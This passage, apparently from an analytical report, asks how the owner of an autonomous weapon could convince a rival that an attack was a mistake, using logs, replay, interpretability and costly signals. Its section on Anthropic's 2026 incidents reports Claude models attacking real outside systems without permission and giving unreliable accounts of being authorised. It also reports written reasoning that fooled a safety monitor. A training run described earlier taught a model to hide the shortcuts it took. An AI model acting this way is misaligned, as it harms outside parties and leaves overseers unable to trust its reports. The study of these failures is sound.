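All of these records need a common clock. Fogarty's team had to estimate the times of some events and warned that their sequence might not be exact. If the clocks in the patrol boat's camera and gun computer differ by two seconds, the log could show the boat firing before the event that supposedly provoked it. Identifiers need the same care, because one number can refer to different aircraft at different times. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474, and the linked ships then settled on 4131. About three minutes later,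 a British warship's data assigned 4474 to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and an operator on the Vincennes briefly called that number up. Fogarty was able to rule out a mix-up between the two tracks only because the tapes showed what each number had referred to at each moment.

### The patrol boat's log

For the boat in the blockade, the relevant part of the log might look like this. The details are invented.

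| Time (UTC) | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 04:00:00 | Shore sends message 1: patrol the blockade line, return fire only if attacked | Whether it was ordered |
| 04:00:05 | Boat starts up with model version 4.2 and a return-fire threshold of 0.90 | Why the system acted so; whether it will happen again |
| 05:29:50 | Link to shore drops after message 212 | Whether it was ordered |
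| 05:31:12.0 | Radar and camera pick up a vessel 2,100 metres away | What happened |
| 05:32:40.1 | Camera records three flashes on the vessel's foredeck | What happened; why the system acted so |
| 05:32:40.6 | Model scores the flashes: attack 0.93, warning shots 0.05, other 0.02 | Why the system acted so |
| 05:32:43.2 | Gun fires 22 rounds | What happened |
| 05:36:05.0 | Link returns; shore orders the boat to cease fire and go back to port | Whether it was ordered; whether it will happen again |

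The rival can check some of this immediately. The cutter's crew know whether they fired warning shots or used a signal lamp at 05:32, and their radar will show where both vessels were. If the rival was jamming radio in the area, its electronic warfare unit will know whether the link could have dropped at the time logged. Entries the rival can confirm from its own records are more valuable than a larger amount of data it has to take on trust.

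No entry looks like an order to attack, but it is hard to prove that none was sent. It helps a little if the owner can produce messages 1 to 212 without a gap, because anyone who suspects it of removing an order must then suppose that it also renumbered the rest. Showing that nobody altered the log is a separate problem and depends on steps the owner took before the dispute.

The threshold is more awkward for the owner. Someone chose 0.90, and that person or someone else decided that the boat could return fire without approval. The rival could accept every entry as genuine and still argue that sending such a boat into a blockade came close to ordering the shots. To answer that, the owner would need records of how it chose and tested the setting, and those are not kept on the boat.

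The log only partly explains why the system acted as it did. It shows that 0.93 exceeded the 0.90 threshold and that the gun fired about two and a half seconds later, but not why three flashes produced 0.93, which depends on computations inside the network. The version number is probably the most useful item in the log for the fourth question. The navy can use it to identify which other boats run the same model with the same threshold, then recall those boats that morning and leave the others at sea.

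### Replay and why it can fail

Replay means running the same software on the recorded inputs to see whether it produces the same results. Engineers load the archived model and settings onto matching hardware, feed in the sensor data with its original timing, and compare each score with the one in the log. The navy did something similar in 1988, when it staged a partial reconstruction of the shootdown for Crowe and Carlucci on an Aegis mock-up at Wallops Island.

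If the boat's software scores the flashes at 0.93 and fires again when the recording is replayed, the owner has shown that the software and the scene were enough to produce the shots. A secret order is then not needed to explain them, though one could still have existed. Engineers can also change one thing at a time, such as removing the flashes or raising the threshold to 0.95, and see whether the software still fires. This helps them judge whether the incident could happen again, because a proposed repair is clearly inadequate if the software still fires on the original recording.

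Missing inputs are a common reason that replay fails. A tracking program carries information forward from earlier frames, so a recording that starts ten seconds before the shot may omit the moment when the software first marked the cutter as suspicious. Video compression causes a subtler form of this problem by discarding fine detail that a person would not miss but a neural network may have used.

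The model may also have changed since the incident. If the navy updates its boats' software every night and keeps only the latest version, the version in use when the boat fired will be gone by morning. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list changes in behavior in response to new inputs among the problems that older weapons rules did not anticipate. A model that adjusts itself at sea has no single version to archive, so the boat would have to save a copy of the model's weights when it fires.

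Even with the right model and complete inputs, two runs can give slightly different scores. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The parallel processors that run neural networks may add millions of terms in an order that varies from run to run. The effect on a score is usually tiny, but it could move a score from 0.9001 to 0.8999, across a threshold of 0.9. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this slows the computation. A navy that expects to replay incidents should probably accept the slowdown in advance.

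Replay is hardest when several systems act on one another. If the boat got some of its data from a drone overhead, engineers also need the drone's log and the delay on each message. The Vincennes shared tracks with other ships over a data link that was interrupted for 28 seconds during the critical minutes. A replay that ignored the interruption would show a picture that the crew never had. People are also part of the loop, and engineers cannot reproduce a frightened operator's reactions in a replay.

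If a replay does not reproduce the shot, the cause may be rounding or a lost frame, but a suspicious rival could conclude that a command caused the shot and was left out of the data. The owner would be wise to run the replay privately before promising anyone a demonstration.

### Getting the data back

Recorded data can't help explain an incident if the only log sinks with the boat. One high-definition camera produces about 187 megabytes of uncompressed video every second, and sending one second of that video over a satellite link of one megabit per second would take about 25 minutes. A boat therefore can't stream its raw sensor data home. It has to send a smaller record of positions, scores, commands and link status, and keep the video on board. The smaller record may be enough for the first hours of a crisis, because it shows most of what happened and partly shows whether anyone ordered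 it.

Jamming can stop the boat from sending its log to shore as it is written. ARI's strongest operational case for autonomy is that a machine that depends on a link to its operator stops being useful where an enemy has cut that link. An unwanted shot is also most likely to surprise the boat's owner in these places, where nobody on shore is receiving the log. The boat can store its entries and send them once the link returns, as in the example above, but the owner will then have several minutes of history that no one witnessed from outside.

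The vehicle may not come back, and its data may be lost with it. A loitering munition destroys its own recorder when it works as intended, and much of what investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned about the Russian drones came from ones that had failed to explode. A navy can reduce the risk by using a recorder that floats free when a boat sinks, or by having nearby vehicles store copies of each other's entries, but both methods give an enemy more chances to capture the data. The other side may also keep what it finds. American investigators asked Iran through diplomatic channels for the airliner's flight recorder and wreckage, but had received neither when Fogarty finished his report.

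### What the rules require

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls for the relevant personnel to be able to understand, audit and explain a weapon's technology and the data behind it. It also makes the department's director of testing responsible for standards on collecting data after a weapon enters service. The policy section does not specify what an incident log must contain or how long anyone must keep it, though an engineer could infer a duty to keep good logs from these provisions. The relevant personnel are the department's own people, so the policy section was not written with a foreign government in mind.

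This text was still the latest version in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. On 5 June, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. According to CSIS, the memorandum also requires that people can monitor the outcomes of military AI systems and correct them, which would be difficult without records. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. CSIS wants the new version to cover the software that selects targets and directs force, as well as the weapons. If the Pentagon agreed, the requirement for auditable data sources would apply to systems like Maven.

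ARI goes further and proposes that Congress require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defense. Nobody could check compliance unless the system logged when the target appeared on the screen and when the person responded. ARI also wants suppliers to document a model's training data and known failures before they win a contract. After an incident, the system's owner could use that document to show that a fault was already on record, though this might embarrass the owner as much as help.

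Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI across the armed forces rather than weapons alone. One of the ethical principles it puts into practice is that the relevant people should adequately understand AI systems and their outputs. Like the American directive, it is an internal policy and gives a rival government no right to inspect anything.

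The European Union's AI Act requires logging for some AI systems, but Article 2 excludes those used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, such as software used only to pick military targets. Article 12 requires that high-risk systems, which can include software that screens job applicants, be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Providers and users must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

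Rules for automated cars provide a more concrete model. UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without the driver's constant attention. Each car must have a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Every entry carries a date and time, and investigators must be able to tell which software version was running. The recorder must remain readable after a serious crash.

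The recorder's main purpose is to establish whether the person or the machine was driving. The regulation does not require it to store camera images or classification scores, so its data would not explain why a car failed to detect a pedestrian. A naval version would need to record the operating mode, each human command and each shot. These entries would take up a few kilobytes and reveal very little about how the boat recognizes its targets.

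## Can anyone say why a neural network chose as it did?

The patrol boat's log doesn't record why the network gave the three flashes an attack score of 0.93, above the threshold of 0.90. To find out, engineers can mark the parts of the image that raised the score, rerun the network on altered recordings, or trace the computation inside it. If a system includes a language model, they can also read the reasoning the model wrote before answering.

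### Marking the part of the image that mattered

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a share of the network's score. In the simplest version for images, engineers cover one small square with grey, run the network again and note how far the score falls. They then move the square and repeat. If covering the cutter's foredeck lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.20 and covering the sky doesn't change it, they color the foredeck red and leave the sky blank. Faster versions use calculus to estimate, for every pixel at once, how much the score would change if that pixel were slightly brighter.

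The resulting heat map is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method produces it after the decision. For the patrol boat, it could quickly expose a crude fault, such as a reaction to glare on the water. It couldn't show how the network interpreted the flashes. A red patch over the foredeck fits a network that confuses warning shots with aimed fire equally well as one that treats any sudden light on a ship as gunfire.

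Some heat maps hardly depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random numbers and found that some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps. Other methods passed the test, producing different maps once the weights were replaced. A rival admiral shown a heat map that outlines a gun would have no way of knowing which kind of method produced it.

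### Rerunning the patrol boat with one thing changed

A counterfactual test is closer to an ordinary experiment. It replays the recording with one thing changed. Suppose engineers have already reproduced the original shot, and the incident happened at dawn. The results might look like these invented scores.

| Change to the recording | Attack score | Does the gun fire at 0.90? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | Yes |
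| Flashes painted out | 0.20 | No |
| Cutter keeps its distance instead of closing in | 0.60 | No |
| Flashes painted out and cutter keeps its distance | 0.10 | No |
| Cutter's gun points well away from the boat | 0.92 | Yes |
| Midday light instead of dawn | 0.71 | No |

The flashes, the approach and the poor light pushed the score over the threshold only in combination. The fifth row is the damaging one for the software, because a sailor tells a warning shot from an attack largely by where the gun is pointing, and that made no difference to the network's score. A rival's officers could follow this explanation: "At dawn, the boat mistakes warning shots from an approaching ship for an attack, wherever the gun points." Nobody had to examine the network's internal workings to get it.

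These tests have weaknesses. Painting out the flashes leaves an artificial patch of deck, and a network may react oddly to it. The midday version requires either a simulator or a real cutter at sea, and the cutter would take days to arrange. Engineers also find only the causes they think to test. One high-definition frame contains about six million numbers, and if a streak of rust on the cutter's bow had raised the score, none of the six rows would show it.

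An image network with fixed weights gives practically the same score every time for the same image, so engineers need only one run for each change they test. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may recommend a strike in one run and advise against it in the next. Engineers then need dozens or hundreds of runs for each change, and can report only how often the behavior occurred.

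### Tracing the computation inside

Interpretability researchers try to follow the calculation itself. Individual units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to rewrite the first one's activity in terms of "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. People can often name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. Researchers then work out which features feed into which others, a chain they call a circuit. To test the circuit, they suppress a feature and see whether the output changes as expected.

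In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied this to one of the company's Claude models. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering Austin. When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. Ideally, a claim that an incident was an accident would rest on similar evidence, with an identified intermediate step and an experiment showing that the step affected the output.

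But the researchers got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for prompts of a few dozen words, understanding a circuit took a person several hours, and the method captured only part of the computation. A navy's image network is much smaller than Claude and might be easier to trace, but its engineers would have to explain one particular decision, whether or not it was a convenient example.

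Newer tools produce results that are easier to read. Natural language autoencoders turn a model's internal activity into a paragraph of English. The template lens measures how closely that activity resembles what normally precedes a given word. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) used both to study a model that had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated when they were real. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model's written reasoning called the surroundings simulated, the English readout indicated that the surroundings were real. The template lens detected activity associated with words of doubt, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences calling the surroundings simulated, against 8.2% in comparable text.

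That might mean the model had doubts that it never wrote down, but the investigators called the evidence weak. The autoencoder's readouts can contain made-up details, and some have explanations that don't involve hidden doubts. For instance, "Building a justification for continuing" may simply describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for why it could go on.

This is a low standard of proof for arms control. Fujimoto and Benz compare it with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors had to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. The inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads, and trained experts on either side could check those measurements against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz find that interpretability cannot yet produce conclusive evidence that AI experts everywhere would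 accept. If a model's own makers describe their readings as weakly suggestive, a hostile government is unlikely to find them more convincing.

### What a language model writes about its own reasons

The patrol boat's image network produces no written reasoning, but a decision-support system may contain a language model that writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before it recommends a target. This record is made at the time of the decision, and non-experts can read it. It would be the obvious thing to show a rival if readers could rely on it to reflect what actually produced the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness.

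One way to test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer is to plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues to multiple-choice exam questions, such as a hint that pointed to one of the options. When the cue affected the answer, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length, described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a comparable DeepSeek model without that training. Chua and Evans found this large improvement promising, but in about two in five cases, someone reading R1's reasoning would still have found a plausible argument that omitted the real influence.

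An average like 59% can also hide differences between types of hint. A review of such studies, *Lie to Me* (2026), describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If military models behave similarly, their reasoning may be most likely to omit influences that seemed useful at the time. An old database label that saves an analyst an hour would probably be one such influence.

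*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds the same problem on ordinary benchmark questions, without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse, and supports it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason did better here too, but were still not entirely faithful.

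Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of its choices. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, vocabulary associated with shortcuts fell by 61% during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model less likely to mention its shortcuts.

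This was a small run, and no production model came out of it, but a defense contractor could easily repeat the mistake. If its engineers penalized a targeting model whenever its reasoning sounded too eager to strike, the model might learn to recommend the same strikes in more careful language. After an incident, the log would then make the decision look better than it was.

A reader with access to the model can test its written reasoning instead of trusting it. *Lie to Me* describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it. If breaking a crucial step doesn't change the final answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. A rival who receives only a printout of the reasoning can't run this test.

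### An explanation written with full access

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to explain an incident in which Claude models taking part in security exercises had attacked the systems of outside organizations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. Anthropic was in a much better position to explain the incident than the patrol boat's owner would be, because it had the models and the full transcripts, could rerun both as often as it liked, and faced no threat of military retaliation.

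Anthropic staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, identified three incidents the next day and contacted the affected organizations from 27 July. On 30 July the company published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the models' tendency to act as their developers intend). According to this account, the models had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise.

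About six weeks later, the September assessment withdrew that judgment. Anthropic conceded that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude had written. By then it had found a fourth incident that its first search had missed, and had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. For the original three incidents, investigators read the models' reasoning, paused the transcripts to question the models, used the interpretability tools described above, and reran the models from chosen points with edited evidence.

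The reruns produced the clearest results. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. Investigators reran the model from that part of the transcript, adding one piece of information at a time, and counted how often it still acted against the real system.

| Added to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real system |
|---|---|
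| Nothing | about 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | about 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | about 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

So the model's behavior depended much more on whether it had permission than on whether the target was real. That is a reason in the everyday sense of the word, and developers can act on it.

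The reruns with a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, showed that its written reasoning could change without its behavior changing. At one decision point, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model reasoned that it was, or might be, real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which the model went ahead stayed at about 45%, though it should have fallen if a belief that it was in a simulation had been driving its behavior. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped this line of attack altogether, and in 22% of those reruns the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

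Reruns also cast doubt on the most reassuring part of the July account, in which an internal research model stopped its attack after recognizing a real company. Anthropic had cautiously taken this as a sign that more advanced models might respond better. When investigators replayed the transcript from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so its restraint in the original run was probably luck.

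Asking the models directly was less reliable. Opus 4.7 answered that it was authorized in 75% of cases, but when investigators asked who had given the authorization, its answer was always that its actions were not permitted. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary questioning and 27% when promised that its answer would be private. Its written reasoning also misled one of the company's monitors, an AI system that looks for reckless behavior. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions with access to that reasoning and about half without it.

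Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favored carrying on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no single root cause, but thought that leaving some alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training had probably contributed. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. They trusted the written reasoning and the answers to questions more than the reruns and the interpretability tools, because they had more experience interpreting the first two.

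The incidents were harder to analyze than a single shot from a patrol boat, because each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours and some transcripts contained around two thousand actions. A navy might therefore complete its own reruns in days. Anthropic established within about a day that its models had entered real systems, but it needed six more weeks to explain why in terms it was willing to stand behind. Its first explanation was sincere but wrong, and the error favored the company. During a blockade, a rival would hardly accept a revised explanation as routine scientific progress. Anthropic has also agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluation group, for an initial eight weeks.

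### When the explainer has a stake in the answer

Anthropic at least needed to know the truth to repair its models. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls a situation cooperative when the people giving and receiving an explanation want the same thing, as engineers do when they debug a model together, and adversarial when their interests conflict. In the paper's example, a bank has refused a loan, and the customer wants grounds for a challenge while the bank wants an explanation that nobody can challenge. The owner of the patrol boat is in the bank's position.

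Bordt and colleagues argue that a bank can pick the explanation it likes for a loan decision without lying, because respectable methods disagree so much. They ran four attribution methods on one model's prediction about one person, using a dataset with twelve facts per person. One method attributed a large share of the prediction to the first fact, while another ranked the ninth as most important. In a credit dataset with twenty facts per person, they found more than 100 different correct ways to complete the sentence "you would have received the loan if...".

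The explainer can also influence the explanation by choosing the model. Bordt and colleagues trained two models that agreed on 94% of their predictions, and got different explanations even for a case on which both agreed. On a dataset of breast cancer cases, they compared a model that was 96% accurate with the same type of model trained on random labels, which had learned nothing useful. The two models' explanations looked much alike. They conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, so a skeptic has nothing to check the explanation against.

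The invented scores for the patrol boat show how this could work in a crisis. The boat's owner would like to say that the cutter's captain provoked the boat by coming too close. With the flashes present, the approach raised the score from 0.60 to 0.93, a contribution of 0.33. Without them, it raised the score from 0.10 to 0.20, a contribution of only 0.10. SHAP, a popular method based on a formula for dividing a team's winnings among its members, averages the two to get 0.215. All three figures are correct, but the owner's foreign ministry can be expected to publish 0.33 because it best supports the claim of provocation.

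Bordt and colleagues worked with tables of personal data, so their percentages don't carry over to images. The underlying problem is probably worse for images, because the credit has to be divided among far more inputs. They also limit their criticism. The same methods can be very useful to the navy's own engineers, who want to find the fault.

They recommend that an outsider ignore the explanation and test the system directly. An examiner who can submit inputs and see the outputs can look for bad behavior without the owner's help. The examiner needs to choose the tests, however. The table of reruns for the patrol boat would be much stronger evidence if the rival's engineers had chosen the rows, since the owner could otherwise have run sixty variations and published the six that suited it. But a navy would be reluctant to let an outsider run unlimited tests of what its boats shoot at.

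### Is a machine easier to question than a person?

Human motives are opaque too, so this standard might seem unfair to machines. Fogarty's inquiry never established why a petty officer on the Vincennes called out false altitudes, and had to settle for a psychological theory. Investigators couldn't put him back at his console on the same morning to see what he would have done if the airliner had taken off on time, but they can rerun the patrol boat's network on the same dawn's data ten thousand times, changing the inputs to see what alters its choice.

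For an image network with fixed weights, this is a good argument. Investigators can change one circumstance, rerun the same network and see what it does, which a court-martial cannot do with a sailor. Reruns also do not depend on anyone's memory or honesty about their own motives.

The argument is weaker for language models. Anthropic warns that its edited transcripts could not perfectly reproduce the original conditions. When it tested newer models in simulations of one incident, they did serious harm only after writing that their surroundings were fake, so how they would behave in a real system remains uncertain. For any kind of model, the advantage belongs to whoever has the software, because a rival watching a demonstration can't tell whether the network shown is the one that was on the boat.

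Even a perfect rerun explains only the machine's behavior, while the rival mainly suspects the people who sent it. A navy that wanted to fire on the cutter without giving an order could send a boat it knew would mistake warning shots at dawn for an attack, and every row of the table would be the same.

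## What makes a rival believe that an attack was a mistake?

A navy that had meant to attack the cutter would also apologize and blame the software. The rival's leaders know this, so they learn very little from an accident claim alone. They can learn more if the owner then does something that a guilty government would probably avoid.

### Signals that a guilty state would not send

A costly signal is an act that carries information because a state with hostile intent would be unlikely to take it. The American political scientists Robert Jervis and James Fearon did much to develop the idea. In a 1970 book, Jervis contrasted signals, which a liar can send as easily as an honest government, with indices, which observers trust because they are hard to fake. A diplomatic note denying any order to fire is a signal in Jervis's sense. The cutter's own radar track of the patrol boat is closer to an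 index, because the boat's owner could not have edited it.

Fearon (1997) distinguishes two kinds of signal by when the sender bears the cost. A government sinks costs when it spends something it can't get back whatever happens next, such as the expense of moving troops to a border. It ties its hands when it makes a commitment that will hurt it only if it backs out. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, give the standard example of a leader who publicly threatens another country and would face punishment at home for not following through. The government that owns the patrol boat could do either. It could sink a cost by paying the families of the dead, or tie its hands by publicly promising to release the boat's log within a week.

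A signal is more convincing if sending it would hurt a guilty government more than an innocent one. Ten million dollars in compensation costs both the same, and a guilty government may be willing to pay that to avoid retaliation. Letting the rival inspect the log of the attack would reveal some of an innocent navy's secrets, but it would also show that a guilty navy's claim of a mistake was false.

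### The patrol boat and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how large this difference can be. Suppose the rival initially sees a 30% chance that the attack was deliberate, and thinks a government would apologize 90% of the time after an accident and 80% of the time after an attack it had ordered. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

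Out of 1,000 such incidents, 300 would be attacks and 700 would be accidents. Apologies would follow 240 of the attacks and 630 of the accidents. A rival that hears an apology is therefore facing one of 870 cases, of which 240 are deliberate:

P(attack, given an apology) = (0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.24 / 0.87 ≈ 28%

The apology has lowered the rival's suspicion by only about two percentage points. Suppose the owner also opens the boat's sealed log to a neutral laboratory, and that a government would do this 50% of the time after an accident but only 5% of the time after an attack. The log would then be opened after 350 accidents and 15 attacks, so the chance that this was an attack falls to 15 in 365, or about 4%.

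| What the owner might do | Likelihood after an accident | Likelihood after an attack | Suspicion if it does so | Suspicion if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologize | 90% | 80% | 28% | 46% |
| Recall every boat of the same type | 60% | 15% | 10% | 48% |
| Open the sealed log to a neutral laboratory | 50% | 5% | 4% | 45% |

The last column shows why governments should apologize even though an apology proves little. Nearly everyone apologizes after an accident, so a missing apology suggests that the attack was deliberate. The column also shows that an innocent navy raises suspicion if it keeps its log closed to protect its secrets, because the rival can't distinguish its reasons from a guilty navy's.

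In this example, a recall reduces suspicion less than the log does, but the rival can confirm it without a laboratory by watching the boats return on its own radar that same morning.

The results depend heavily on how suspicious the rival already is. If it is 80% sure that the attack was deliberate, an apology lowers that to 78%, and even opening the log lowers it only to 29%. The results also depend on how easily the rival thinks the owner could fake the evidence. If it believes that a guilty navy would forge a log and open it 40% of the time, opening the log lowers its suspicion from 30% to only 26%.

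Real leaders don't apply the formula, and they may not weigh evidence evenly. Jervis's later work showed how cognitive biases distort the way leaders read an adversary's intentions and can start a spiral of hostility from a harmless beginning (summarized briefly in Payne, *AI Arms and Influence*, 2026).

### The Belgrade embassy, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The next day, in *U.S. Deeply Regrets Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (1999), Defense Secretary William Cohen and CIA director George Tenet called the bombing an error and said the embassy was certainly not the intended target. After a hotline call went unanswered, President Bill Clinton spoke to President Jiang Zemin on 14 May, apologized again and promised a thorough investigation.

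Thomas Pickering, an under secretary of state, took the results to Beijing in mid-June. He brought officials from the White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, along with maps and satellite photographs. His presentation, *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999), attributed the bombing to three failures.

The first was a bad method of finding a building. The CIA wanted to strike the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency and knew its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but the bombs needed coordinates. An intelligence officer took buildings with known addresses on streets about a mile away, drew parallel lines from them to the boulevard, and wrongly assumed that the house numbers followed the same pattern on all these streets. The estimated location was the embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters. The US military teaches soldiers this technique for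 navigating on land, and Pickering called it totally inappropriate for precision targeting.

A check against the databases should then have exposed the error, but they still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. The list of buildings to avoid drew on the same outdated information as the target database, so comparing them did not reveal the mistake. A 1997 report gave the correct address, but nobody had entered it in the databases.

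Finally, the reviews were circular. Staff in Europe checked the target's coordinates against the database entry that contained those coordinates, much as reviewers at Minab kept revalidating an old label. One intelligence officer suspected that the building was not the procurement agency, though he did not know it was an embassy. He tried to check with colleagues, but after missed phone calls and poor follow-up, he was still trying when the building was bombed.

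China rejected this long and embarrassing confession. Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan told Pickering that China "cannot accept the conclusion that the bombing was a mistake", according to CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing*. The Independent reported that Chinese state television broadcast a 15-minute rebuttal.

China's main objection was that the United States must have known where the embassy was. Pickering conceded that American diplomats must have visited the new building and that its address was in the phone book. The more capable a rival believes a military to be, the less plausible it will find a chain of blunders. In Bayesian terms, the Chinese started with a high estimate of deliberate intent because they thought so highly of American intelligence. Politics probably raised that estimate further. The National Intelligence Council's *Recent Chinese Leadership Priorities and Their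 Implications for the United States* (1999) reports that thirteen American specialists who met that June thought the war over Kosovo had reinforced Chinese leaders' anxiety about American "hegemonism".

The evidence also came entirely from the United States, the country accused of the attack. Chinese officials could look at Pickering's charts, but they could not independently confirm how an officer in Washington had drawn lines on a map. Admitting incompetence embarrasses a government, but one that had bombed an embassy on purpose would gladly accept that embarrassment, so the admission was only slightly stronger evidence than an apology.

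The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing* lists four demands that China made on 10 May, including severe punishment for those responsible. Such punishment might have been stronger evidence of a mistake, because a government that had ordered the strike would hesitate to punish people for obeying when they could reveal the order. Pickering offered no names. He said that interviews were continuing and that no one person or organization was responsible for the mistake. That may well have been true, but to Beijing it must have looked as if the US government was protecting its own people.

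The way Washington handled the explanation did not help either. Pickering arrived almost six weeks after the bombing and admitted that some early American statements had been "confused and contradictory". According to Time's *Trying to Build Bridges in China, but Burning Others*, American officials briefed reporters on his visit only after Xinhua, the Chinese news agency, had outlined his arguments. Washington released the full text on 6 July, after the Chinese public had heard the rebuttal.

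Still, a public rejection doesn't reliably show what leaders privately believe. Chinese leaders had condemned the attack at rallies and on television, so accepting Pickering's account would have been awkward at home. China suspended high-level military exchanges and talks on arms control and human rights, but the two governments kept negotiating. On 30 July the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the casualties, and in December it agreed to pay another $28 million for the damage to Chinese property.

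### The Russian Il-20, 2018

On 17 September 2018, a Syrian missile fired in response to an Israeli raid in Latakia province brought down a Russian Il-20 reconnaissance plane near the Syrian coast, killing all 15 people on board. Israel had not fired the missile, but it had to persuade Moscow that its pilots had not used the Russian plane as cover, which is slightly different from claiming that an attack was an accident.

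Israel moved much faster than the United States had in 1999. Isachenkov (2018) reported that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu quickly called President Vladimir Putin to express sorrow and offer detailed data, and that a delegation led by the Israeli air force chief was in Moscow three days after the loss. The delegation brought recordings of conversations between the Israeli air force and Russian forces in Syria, according to Israel Hayom's *Russia blames Israel entirely for plane shot down over Syria* (2018). These were better evidence than anything Pickering had because the Russians had been on the other end of the line and could check them against their own recordings. The Israelis also took questions, and a senior officer quoted by the Russian news agency TASS said they had shown that the Syrians fired after the Israeli jets had left the area.

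But Russia had taken a position before the delegation arrived. On 18 September its defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, told his Israeli counterpart that Israel was "fully to blame" (MPR News, *Russia blames Israel for shooting down of plane off Syria*, 2018). The defense ministry called the raid a deliberate provocation. On 23 September, two days after the delegation flew home, the ministry published its own minute-by-minute account, based on Russian radar readings, which again put all the blame on Israel.

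Russia and Israel even disagreed about how much warning Israel had given on the line that their forces in Syria used to avoid collisions. Russia said less than a minute, while Israel said several minutes, according to Al Bawaba's *Moscow Slams Israel of Misleading Russia on Shooting Ilyushin Il-20 Jet*, which also lists a recording of the call among the evidence that Israel presented. A recording can establish when a call began, but the length of the warning also depends on when the first bomb fell. The patrol boat's owner therefore has reason to be cautious about shared data, because the rival's sensors can confirm the owner's log but also give the rival material for a competing account.

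Russia had reasons to resist Israel's account whatever the recordings contained. Syria was its ally, and the missile came from a Soviet-made S-200 system, so blaming reckless Syrian gunners would have embarrassed both countries.

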